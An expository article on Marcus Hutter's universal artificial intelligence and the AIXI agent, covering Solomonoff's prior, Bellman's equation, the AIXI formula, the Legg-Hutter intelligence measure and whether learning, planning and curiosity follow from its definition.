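# Can curiosity, planning and learning be derived from universal induction and decision theory?

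## Universal induction, sequential decisions and the agent AIXI

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would act in a world about which it knows nothing in advance. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction covers the forecasting of data from an unknown source. Sequential decision theory, associated mainly with Richard Bellman, covers the choice of actions whose consequences are uncertain and spread out over time. Together they define a single agent, AIXI, and one equation determines everything it does. The "XI" in its name stands for the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs about its world. The equation contains no separate instruction to learn, plan or be curious. The theory's defenders and critics have since debated whether AIXI does these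 things anyway, and in what sense they follow from the definition.

AIXI combines decision theory and universal induction, both of which are several decades older. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundations of modern decision theory in 1944, and Bellman published the Bellman equations in 1957. Solomonoff's paper "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" appeared in 1964. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, points out that the two lines of work were unconnected until the first report on AIXI in April 2000, the 62-page *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000). A book followed in 2005. The current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), has 500 pages and covers the twenty years of work since. The theory is still used as a reference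 point outside its own small field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, places universal AI at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

The theory starts from an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment then returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In an example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), a chess-playing agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every other moment.

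Write $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ for the action, observation and reward of cycle $k$. The full record up to a given moment is the *history*, and $h_{<k}$ stands for everything that happened before cycle $k$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history. An environment $\nu$ is a probability rule too: for every history and every next action, it gives the probabilities of the observation and reward that come back. Policy and environment between them settle how likely any course of events is. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, where $e_i$ stands for the observation and reward of cycle $i$ taken together, the probability of a history of length $t$ is

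$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}\,a_i).$$

As the agent and environment take turns, this product multiplies together the agent's probability of each action and the environment's probability of each response.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from reward, usually assumes that some present "state" contains everything relevant to what happens next. A chess position is nearly such a state, since it hardly matters how the pieces got there. Hutter's set-up is more general because what happens next can depend on the whole history, including whether the agent locked a door ten thousand cycles ago. But because the history always grows, no situation ever repeats, so an agent cannot just tabulate what worked last time in the same situation.

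Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two computing machines, each reading the tape on which the other writes. Their roles are symmetric until reward is introduced. Only the agent has a task, which is to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter's reason for this asymmetry was practical, since people will be part of the agent's environment and "want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

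### Solomonoff's prior

We consider prediction before action because it is simpler: a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. A wrong guess about tomorrow's weather doesn't change the weather, whereas a wrong move in chess changes the rest of the game.

Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the problem of induction by asking what comes next in the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. Most people recognise the digits of π and answer 2. The fraction 355/113 also begins with these six digits and continues with 2, but its eighth digit is 9, whereas that of π is 6. Infinitely many other rules fit the six digits, and many of them continue with something other than 2. The problem is to justify preferring one continuation over the others.

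The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations. This guards against discarding the truth too early, but on its own it is useless for prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the problem with a watch that reads one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has moved the hands forward as a joke. If every consistent explanation counts equally, the watch is no help in working out the time. Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, makes the watch useful again. Taken strictly, though, it means discarding all the other explanations, including the true one if a friend really did move the hands.

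Solomonoff's way out was to keep all the hypotheses, as Epicurus would have it, and to give the simpler ones more weight, as Occam would. That still leaves "simple" undefined, and here Alan Turing's work comes in. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a *universal machine* is one that can run any program. Fix one such machine, $U$, and a hypothesis about the data becomes a program that prints the data. Its complexity is its length in bits. Solomonoff gave each program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$ and defined the prior probability of a string $x$ as

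$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$. (It counts each program only up to the bit at which it has printed $x$, so that nothing enters twice.)

The weights arise naturally if the machine's program is chosen by coin flips. The probability that the first $\ell$ flips spell out a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so $M(x)$ is the probability that a machine running a random program prints something that begins with $x$. Every hypothesis starts with a weight above zero, but each extra bit halves it, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

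The remaining ingredient is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. After the data $x$, the probability that the next symbol is $b$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$, which is the weight of the programs that print $x$ and then $b$ divided by the weight of all programs that print $x$. A program of this kind keeps its weight until it gets a symbol wrong, and is then eliminated. When the eighth digit in Catt's example turns out to be 6, all the programs that compute 355/113 are eliminated, and the programs that print π make up a larger share of the remaining weight.

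Many real sources are noisy, and for these a second way of writing the same prior is more convenient. Let each hypothesis $\nu$ be a probability rule, which may leave room for chance, and average over the rules:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The average $\xi$ is called the *mixture*. After the data $x$ are observed, the weight of each hypothesis becomes $w_\nu\,\nu(x)/\xi(x)$, so a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did. The mixture's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, using their current weights. For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, one with weight 2/3 that puts the chance of rain at 0.9, and one with weight 1/3 that puts it at 0.3. The mixture's forecast is then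 0.7. The program sum $M$ and the mixture $\xi$ agree up to a constant factor, and the literature uses them interchangeably. Both are called a *universal prior*, meaning starting beliefs that give some weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to those with shorter programs.

Solomonoff proved that these forecasts approach the true probabilities for any computable source. The choice of universal machine matters somewhat, since the shortest program for the same data may be longer on one machine than on another. For any two machines, these lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but the theory does not guarantee that this number is small.

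### Choosing actions when the environment is known

In the other half of the problem, the agent knows exactly which environment it is in, called $\mu$, and only has to decide what to do. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of backgammon, where the dice are random but the rules and odds are known.

Decision theory measures a policy by its *value*, the total reward that it can expect from now until the end of the agent's lifetime, which is cycle $m$:

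$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\,r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m \mid h_{<k}\,\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under $\mu$ and $\pi$. The sum of rewards matters because an agent that cared only about the next reward would be hopeless at chess, where almost every move earns nothing. Hutter adds that finer rewards, such as points for captured pieces, would not solve this problem, because an agent that looks only one move ahead will capture pieces and lose the game.

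A fixed lifetime is awkward when nobody knows how long the agent will run, and the common alternative is *discounting*. Choose a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that lies $j$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^{j}$. Kim and Lee's version of the total is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{j}\,r_{t+j},$$

where the factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1 if the rewards themselves lie in that range. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred cycles away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one, and everything from 459 cycles onward adds up to less than one per cent of the total. Discounting therefore brings in a *horizon*, a distance beyond which the future hardly counts. Hutter was uneasy about this in 2000, and called exponential discounting no real solution for that reason. One alternative he discussed makes the discount depend on the agent's age,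 so that the horizon grows as the agent gets older. He found some appeal in it, remarking that people of a given age seldom plan much further ahead than the number of years they have already lived. The horizon is the one setting in the theory that he regarded as a significant arbitrary choice.

Finding the policy with the highest value looks like a search through an enormous set of rules. Bellman's insight was that the problem breaks up into single steps. Write $V^{*}_{\mu}$ for the best value that any policy can reach. Then

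$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<k}) = \max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\mu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\left[\,r_k + V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<k}\,a_k o_k r_k)\,\right].$$

The value of a situation is the value of the best action available in it. The value of an action is an average over the possible responses, where each response contributes its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. No reward comes after cycle $m$, so the value there is zero. One can therefore start at the last cycle, find the best final action for every history that could lead up to it, and work back one cycle at a time to the present. With discounting, the bracket becomes $(1-\gamma)\,r_k + \gamma V^{*}_{\mu}$ and the logic stays the same. Computer scientists call this procedure *expectimax* because it alternates between taking an expectation and taking a maximum. Hutter calls its optimality obvious by construction.

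All of this assumes that the agent knows $\mu$, which is seldom true outside games with printed rules. In 2003 Hutter mentioned two interpretations of the probabilities in $\mu$. Either the environment is random, like a roll of dice, or it is definite and the probabilities express the agent's ignorance of which environment it is in. Bellman's equation works equally well for both, so an agent that does not know its environment can still use the equation if it has some probabilities to put in. Solomonoff had already shown how to get probabilities from complete ignorance.

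### The AIXI formula

Hutter's step was to put the universal prior where the known environment had been. It needs one adjustment first. Solomonoff's programs print a sequence unprompted, whereas an environment has to respond, so each program $q$ now receives the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards as output. Let $e_i$ again stand for the observation and reward of cycle $i$ taken together, and let the subscript $1{:}m$ mark a whole string from the first cycle to the last. AIXI's action in cycle $k$ is then

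$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Hutter's papers of 2000, 2009 and 2012 give the same expression in slightly different notation. It is easiest to read from right to left.

The sum at the far right adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to a particular string of actions with exactly a particular string of observations and rewards, from the agent's first cycle to its last. The result is the prior probability of those observations and rewards, given the actions. The entries before cycle $k$ are fixed by the actual history, so any program that would have produced a different past contributes nothing. All of AIXI's learning takes place in this sum.

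The bracket holds the rewards that this life would bring from cycle $k$ to the end. It leaves out past rewards, since no action can change them. Those rewards still count as evidence, because a program has to reproduce them along with the observations.

The $\sum_{e_m}$ to the left of the bracket adds up the weighted results for every observation and reward that could arrive in the last cycle, so it acts as an average. The $\max_{a_m}$ beside it picks the action in the last cycle that makes this average highest. The same pair repeats for each earlier cycle, back to the present one. At the left end, $\arg\max$ replaces $\max$, so the formula gives the best action instead of the amount of reward expected from it. AIXI performs that action, receives a real observation and reward, and repeats the whole calculation with a history one cycle longer.

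The sums and maxima alternate, with each maximum coming after the sums for earlier cycles. This lets a later action depend on what the agent has observed by then. If all the maxima stood on the left and all the sums on the right, the agent would have to commit now to a fixed list of actions for the rest of its life, whatever it might see.

The weights of the surviving programs do not add up to one, and the formula does not divide them by their total, as Bayes's rule would. Hutter omits this division because the total is the same for every action under consideration, so it cannot affect which action is best. Although each $q$ is a deterministic program, the sum can represent noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted collection of deterministic ones, which the sum already contains.

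A person must still choose the universal machine $U$, the lifetime $m$, and the sets of possible actions, observations and rewards. Given these, the formula determines AIXI's action after every history, except that ties need a rule to break them. Hutter emphasizes this completeness. AIXI specifies both the prior, which Bayesian statistics leaves to the user, and the source of the probabilities, which decision theory leaves open.

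More recent work by Kim and Lee defines AIXI in two steps. They take any countable collection of environments and any prior that gives each of them some weight, and form the mixture $\xi$. They then define AIXI as the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. In Hutter's original definition, the collection contains every computable environment and the weights are those of the universal prior. AIXI is *Bayes-optimal* by definition, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. An agent with absurd beliefs would also be Bayes-optimal if it acted on them consistently. How well AIXI does in the environment it actually faces therefore needs separate proof. In 2000 Hutter stated his central claim cautiously, writing that "we expect" the model to be universally optimal.

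### A definition, not a program

No computer can run AIXI, because evaluating its sum over programs requires knowing which programs print a given output, and some programs compute forever without printing the next symbol. Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can identify the programs that never finish. One can run more programs for longer and add up the weights as results come in, and the total will approach the correct value, but one can never know how close it is. Hutter calls AIXI's actions "limit-computable" and describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

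Hutter answered those who find such a definition pointless by considering what would happen if computing power were unlimited. Chess would become trivial, because its rules state exactly what counts as winning and a machine could search every line of play. Driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be difficult, because nobody has defined those problems as precisely. In 2003 Hutter suggested AIXI as the missing definition. It describes what an agent in an unknown world should do, exactly enough that only the computation remains.

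## The claim that the traits of intelligence follow from one principle

In his 2012 overview, Hutter argues that the AIXI agent has "all or at least most properties an intelligent rational agent should possess". He compares it with other short rules that have rich consequences. Repeating the step $z \to z^2 + c$ produces endlessly detailed fractal images, and chemistry emerges from the compact theory of quantum electrodynamics. These examples make it plausible that a one-line formula could produce intelligent behaviour, but whether AIXI does so depends on an argument spread over several papers.

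### Five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is success at achieving goals in a wide range of environments.
2. Any goal can take the form of a reward to maximise.
3. An agent that does not know its environment should start from the universal prior.
4. AIXI has the highest expected reward under that prior, and so the highest expected success.
5. If a trait helps an agent to earn reward, the agent that earns the most will have it.

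It follows that AIXI has the traits of intelligence, including learning, planning and curiosity.

Premise 4 restates AIXI's definition. The other premises are open to dispute, and one can accept some without the rest. For instance, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the universal prior. Reward can express a goal only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy the axioms set out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

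Premise 5, which links reward to traits, is less rigorous than it looks. A trait may help in one environment and hurt in another, so "helps" has to mean that it raises average reward over all environments, weighted by the prior. Even then, the best agent may not need the trait. A notebook helps a forgetful person, but AIXI would gain nothing from one because it has its entire history available.

### A measure of intelligence

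Premise 1 has a mathematical version. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with ten definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. (Shane Legg was then Hutter's doctoral student.) The definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment and connect intelligence with some kind of success. Their emphasis on learning and adapting also implies that the individual does not fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter's summary is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, this becomes

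$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the policy $\pi$. The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ comes from the universal prior, so simple environments influence the score most. Capping the total reward removes the need for a discount factor, because each environment already determines how its limited reward is spread over time.

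Legg and Hutter apply the measure to some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless at everything except chess, which is complex enough to get little weight in the measure. A cruder agent scores higher by recording which action has brought the most reward after each observation and taking that action nine times out of ten. But it fails in a playground environment, where resting at the bottom of a slide earns a small reward and climbing earns none, but sliding down earns sixteen times the reward for resting in the same cycle. An agent that chooses actions by the sum of its next two expected rewards will climb. Looking ahead therefore raises the score, as premise 5 requires.

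AIXI gets the highest score of all because it is defined as the agent that maximises the quantity being measured. An agent's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, so $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in the universal mixture, as Jan Leike and Hutter note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). AIXI maximises this value by definition. The measure was also developed from AIXI. In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg describes reasoning that if AIXI really is optimally intelligent, its theory can supply a definition of intelligence. The measure therefore cannot serve as independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Such evidence has to come from the match between the formula and what people already mean by the word.

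The words "wide range" pose another difficulty. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. Choosing a different universal machine can also change how agents rank.

### Does success define intelligence, or only reveal it?

Legg and Hutter accept that the more intelligent choice does not always succeed, and they give an example. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. The questioner then moves on to the next note. After a dozen rounds, a sensible player says yes every time. But the player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg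 and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

Their measure handles such cases by averaging over environments. The dim player does well in this odd environment but loses money in the simpler ones where nobody has a gun. But averaging makes premise 1 depend on premise 3, because which answer is sensible depends on how likely each environment was to begin with, and that requires a prior.

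The main argument for defining intelligence by success is that the definition is general. Legg and Hutter discuss a statement signed by 52 experts, which describes intelligence as a general capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. They reply that these abilities matter because they help an agent achieve its goals, and that intelligence is the *effect* of such abilities. A definition based on the effect also covers machines and animals that reach their goals by means that humans lack. Legg and Hutter admit that an agent without any goal might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) adopts their measure but calls it debatable whether intelligence requires goals.

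The AI researcher François Chollet gives a strong argument against the definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he writes that "skill is merely the output of the process of intelligence". A designer can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge or giving it unlimited practice, but the system may still cope badly with anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance.

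Legg and Hutter can partly answer Chollet's objection, because their measure rewards fast learning: a slow learner misses reward while it learns. But the objection still applies, because the measure doesn't lower an agent's score for what it knows from the start. An agent with ready-made strategies for many simple environments would have little to learn beyond which one it was in, and most of the score comes from simple environments.

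Chollet's own definition faces similar objections. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests based on Chollet's definition may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

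This dispute matters little for explaining where the traits come from, because premises 2 to 5 already imply that the agent with the highest expected reward has whatever traits help it earn that reward. Premise 1 only adds that such an agent deserves to be called intelligent. If Chollet is right, AIXI still learns and plans just as much, and the argument still explains the traits of an extremely successful agent, whether or not that agent counts as intelligent. AIXI would probably do well by his standard too, because it is in one sense efficient at learning from experience. Genewein and colleagues note that Solomonoff's method of prediction, which AIXI uses, has the lowest total prediction error of any method when averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior.

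### Behaviour and mechanism

"AIXI plans" can mean that AIXI acts as a good planner would, or that some process inside it works through possible futures. The argument from reward supports only the claim about how AIXI acts.

An agent's reward depends only on its policy, so reward gives no reason to prefer one mechanism over another that produces the same policy. Suppose that an agent lives for 100 cycles and that the environment can respond in only two ways in each cycle. A table with about $10^{30}$ entries could then list AIXI's action for every situation that might arise. An agent that looked up each action in this table would behave exactly like AIXI and earn the same reward, without weighing hypotheses or considering possible futures.

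The philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind, which holds a conversation by looking up stored replies, to argue against behavioural definitions of intelligence in general. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it works. They also consider understanding relevant only insofar as it affects performance. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

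Legg and Hutter's indifference is reasonable if the goal is to build machines that work, but it limits what they can derive. They write that an agent without reasoning, planning or learning would clearly do worse, but also that intelligence does not come from any specific set of capacities and that capacities unknown in humans might produce it. These statements are compatible if "planning" and "learning" refer to patterns of behaviour. If the words refer to inner processes, the table is a counterexample to premise 5, because it earns as much reward as AIXI without those processes.

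### Four senses of "derived"

Even for behaviour, the traits do not all follow equally firmly. Some are written into AIXI's definition, and others follow from it by a proof. For many traits there is only a plausible argument and no proof. And some may appear only if one adds a premise, such as a special reward or a helpful teacher. Hutter's 2012 paper goes through the traits one by one and is candid about their status: he says that his 2005 book proves some of the claims but that most still await treatment. His comments sort roughly like this:

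| Sense of "derived" | Traits | Hutter's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Written into the definition | Planning, generalisation, memory, learning from reward | The formula alternates maxima and averages, uses Solomonoff's prior and takes in the whole history |
| Proved | Learning from an informative teacher; prediction, in part | Theorems in the 2005 book |
| Plausible but unproved | Creativity, logical reasoning, problem solving, association, other forms of learning | These would help AIXI to earn reward or to model its world |
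| Needs an added premise | Survival in the human world; possibly curiosity | A robot with AIXI as its brain would need a teacher at first; curiosity may need its own reward |

Hutter leaves self-awareness as an open question and consciousness to the philosophers.

An agent may not display an ability just because one of its components has it. Solomonoff's predictor, one of AIXI's two main components, is optimal. But Hutter reports that "only weak and limited rigorous results" exist on whether AIXI would also predict optimally if it were rewarded for correct forecasts, although one would expect it to. The same gap applies to pattern recognition, because Hutter reduces it to prediction.

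Logical reasoning is a more surprising trait to derive, since AIXI has no logic built into it. Hutter saw deduction as a limiting case of uncertain inference, in which the probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1. He wanted to show that AIXI learns to reason logically because doing so earns reward, but he had no proof.

In the 2012 paper, Hutter argues that AIXI should be highly creative, because creative people are often more successful than unimaginative ones and AIXI is "the ultimate success-driven agent". He adds that nobody has formalised or proved this. He goes further in the lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that solving complex problems takes apparent creativity and that AIXI can solve them, so it will appear creative. As examples, he notes that blind evolution produced ecosystems that look designed, and that chess programs using brute-force search sometimes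 make moves that look inspired. He concludes that creativity is "just exploration, filtering, and problem solving". Creativity is easy to derive if one accepts this as a definition, but readers who think it leaves something out will see it as an added premise.

Hutter's list of traits omits curiosity. He raises it later in the paper, among questions about how an AIXI robot would fare in society, asking whether curiosity might kill AIXI or whether "extra reward for curiosity" is necessary. The same question is still in the lecture slides. Genewein and colleagues are more confident, writing that AIXI settles the trade-off between exploring and using what it knows "automatically, or rather, implicitly", because reducing uncertainty often raises the reward it can expect later. Some curious behaviour would then follow from AIXI's definition, but only as long as the agent expects the information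 to be useful.

### Deriving the agent from axioms of choice

The five premises assume that a rational agent has probabilities and maximises expected reward. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) try to derive this from simpler assumptions. They start with rewards and derive probabilities, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had started with probabilities and derived the existence of utilities, which are numbers for how much an agent values each outcome.

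They consider an agent that faces an event with $m$ possible outcomes. A *contract* $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ pays the agent $x_i$ if outcome $i$ occurs, and a negative payment is a loss. The agent has to accept or reject each contract, and Sunehag and Hutter call it rational if it satisfies four conditions:

1. It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. It finds $x$ acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract $-x$ rejectable.
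3. If it accepts two contracts, it also accepts any combination of them in non-negative amounts.
4. It accepts any contract that cannot lose, and does not accept one that is certain to lose.

None of these conditions involves probability. Sunehag and Hutter prove that for any such agent there are unique numbers $p_i \ge 0$, adding up to 1, such that the agent accepts $x$ if $\sum_i p_i x_i > 0$ and rejects it if the sum is negative. The agent therefore behaves as if it had probabilities and maximised expected reward. In their geometric proof, the conditions force the acceptable contracts to fill exactly half of the space of all contracts, and the slope of the flat boundary between the two halves gives the probabilities.

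For example, if an agent accepts a contract on a coin toss that pays 3 for heads and costs 2 for tails, its implicit probability of heads must be at least 0.4. If it also rejects a contract that pays 1 for heads and costs 1 for tails, that probability can be at most 0.5. Its answers to further contracts narrow the range to a single number.

Learning follows from the same conditions. Suppose the agent can bet on two horse races and the first race is over. Its attitude to bets on both races that pay nothing unless the first race ended as it did already determines its attitude to bets on the second race, and Bayes's rule follows from this.

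Sunehag and Hutter reach AIXI by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision. A policy $\pi$ is then like a contract that pays $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ if the true environment is $\nu$. A rational agent chooses a policy that maximises $\sum_\nu w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ for some non-negative weights $w_\nu$, although this result requires an extra technical condition if there are infinitely many environments. They identify this agent as AIXI.

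The identification gives the axioms too much credit, because they do not determine the prior weights. They yield a Bayes-optimal agent with some prior, possibly one that gives the true environment no weight, so the universal prior has to come from elsewhere. The companion paper *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) treats rationality as only one of the principles it needs. The axioms also do not explain where the rewards come from. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* observes that they constrain the agent once somebody has defined the environment and the reward.

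The first condition is also more demanding than it seems, because it requires the agent to have an opinion on every possible contract. Sunehag and Hutter say that an agent with a single task can often manage without probabilities. For example, someone choosing between two pizza companies with equally good pizza and equal prices only needs to believe that one delivers on time more often. An agent needs numerical beliefs only if it must be ready for any reward structure.

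## Learning as the updating of beliefs

Sunehag and Hutter's conditions already oblige a rational agent to revise its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and AIXI's definition has that rule built in. Learning, in this theory, means conditioning the mixture on the history. The weights change by the same rule as in prediction, except that the actions now appear as conditions. By the start of cycle $k$, the weight of environment $\nu$ is

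$$w_\nu(h_{<k}) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{<k}\mid a_{<k})}{\xi(e_{<k}\mid a_{<k})},$$

where $e_{<k}$ stands for all observations and rewards so far and $a_{<k}$ for all actions. Because the environments do not predict the actions, the agent learns nothing about the world from the bare fact that it chose to do something. It learns only from the response.

Suppose an agent considers just three programs, of 2, 3 and 4 bits, which differ in what they predict will happen when it pushes a certain door. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Dividing each weight by their total, 7/16, gives beliefs of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

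| Program | Length | When a push opens the door | Belief at the start | Belief after cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | Always | 4/7 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | In odd-numbered cycles | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| C | 4 bits | In cycle 1 only | 1/7 | 1/3 |

In cycle 1 the agent pushes the door and it opens. All three programs predicted this, so the beliefs stay as they were. In cycle 2 the agent pushes again and the door stays shut, which rules out A. The beliefs in B and C rise to 2/3 and 1/3. B is still twice as probable as C, as at the start, because both programs predicted everything that happened.

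Noisy hypotheses instead gain and lose weight by degrees. In the earlier example, two weather hypotheses had weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and gave rain a chance of 0.9 and 0.3, respectively. A single dry day changes their weights to 2/9 and 7/9.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

If B is the true program and the agent pushes the door in every cycle, the agent gives what actually happens a probability of 1 in cycle 1, 3/7 in cycle 2 and 2/3 in cycle 3. After that only B is left, so every later probability is 1. The product of these probabilities is 2/7, which is the agent's initial belief in B. For any deterministic true program, the product can never fall below the program's initial weight, because the product is a sum over programs that always includes that weight in full. Each observation the agent considered unlikely makes the product much smaller, so the number of such observations is limited.

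Solomonoff turned this observation into a theorem, published in 1978. For a sequence of zeros and ones from a computable source $\mu$, and apart from an additive constant that depends on the universal machine,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

The left side is the sum, over an infinite run, of the expected squared gap between the mixture's forecast and the true probability. The right side is a fixed number, so the gap must shrink to zero.

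Hutter gives a short proof for deterministic sources. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the mixture assigned to the symbol that occurred at step $t$. The error at that step is $1-a_t$, and for any number $a$ between 0 and 1, $(1-a)^2 \le -\tfrac12\ln a$. The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the product of all the $a_t$, and that product is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The total squared error is therefore at most $-\tfrac12\ln 2^{-K(\mu)}$, which equals $\tfrac12 K(\mu)\ln 2$.

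For a source of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. A forecast that misses the true probability by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 1,400, no matter how long the run is. The bound does not limit when they occur. For example, a very short program can print a million zeros and then switch to ones, and the predictor will give the switch a low probability beforehand.

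Hutter extended the result to decisions based on forecasts. Suppose the same 1,000-bit source is so noisy that even someone who knows it exactly would guess wrong a million times. The universal predictor would then make at most about 54,000 additional mistakes on average. The number of additional mistakes can keep growing, but only with the square root of the number of unavoidable ones, so the ratio of additional to unavoidable mistakes shrinks.

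All this assumes that the source is computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that this is an assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate. He also describes a guarantee that doesn't need it. A forecast's *log loss* is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what came next. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any forecaster included in it by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is that forecaster's initial weight. With the universal prior, this bound is roughly the length of the forecaster's program. So if any computable method can predict the world well, the mixture soon does nearly as well.

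### Actions never tried

The convergence proof for prediction also works, almost unchanged, for an agent that acts. Whatever the agent does, its forecasts of the results converge to the truth, and Hutter remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof. But the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes, and to choose well the agent also has to know what would have followed from the others.

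If the agent in the example never pushes the door again after cycle 2, its beliefs in B and C will stay at 2/3 and 1/3, even though its forecasts about what it actually experiences could all be correct. Hutter defines a class of "uniform" environments, in which an agent that accurately predicts the results of the actions it takes will also accurately predict the results of the alternatives. He concedes that some relevant environments fall outside this class.

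His two examples show how serious this is. In the first, only one of a very large number of actions earns reward, and it is always the same one. With about a million actions, specifying the right one takes 20 bits. When predicting a sequence from a 20-bit source, the total squared error would be at most about 7. But an agent that has to find the action by trial may fail a million times, and no strategy can prevent this, since each failure rules out only one action. The agent's predictions are still excellent throughout, because it expects each attempt to fail and nearly all of them do.

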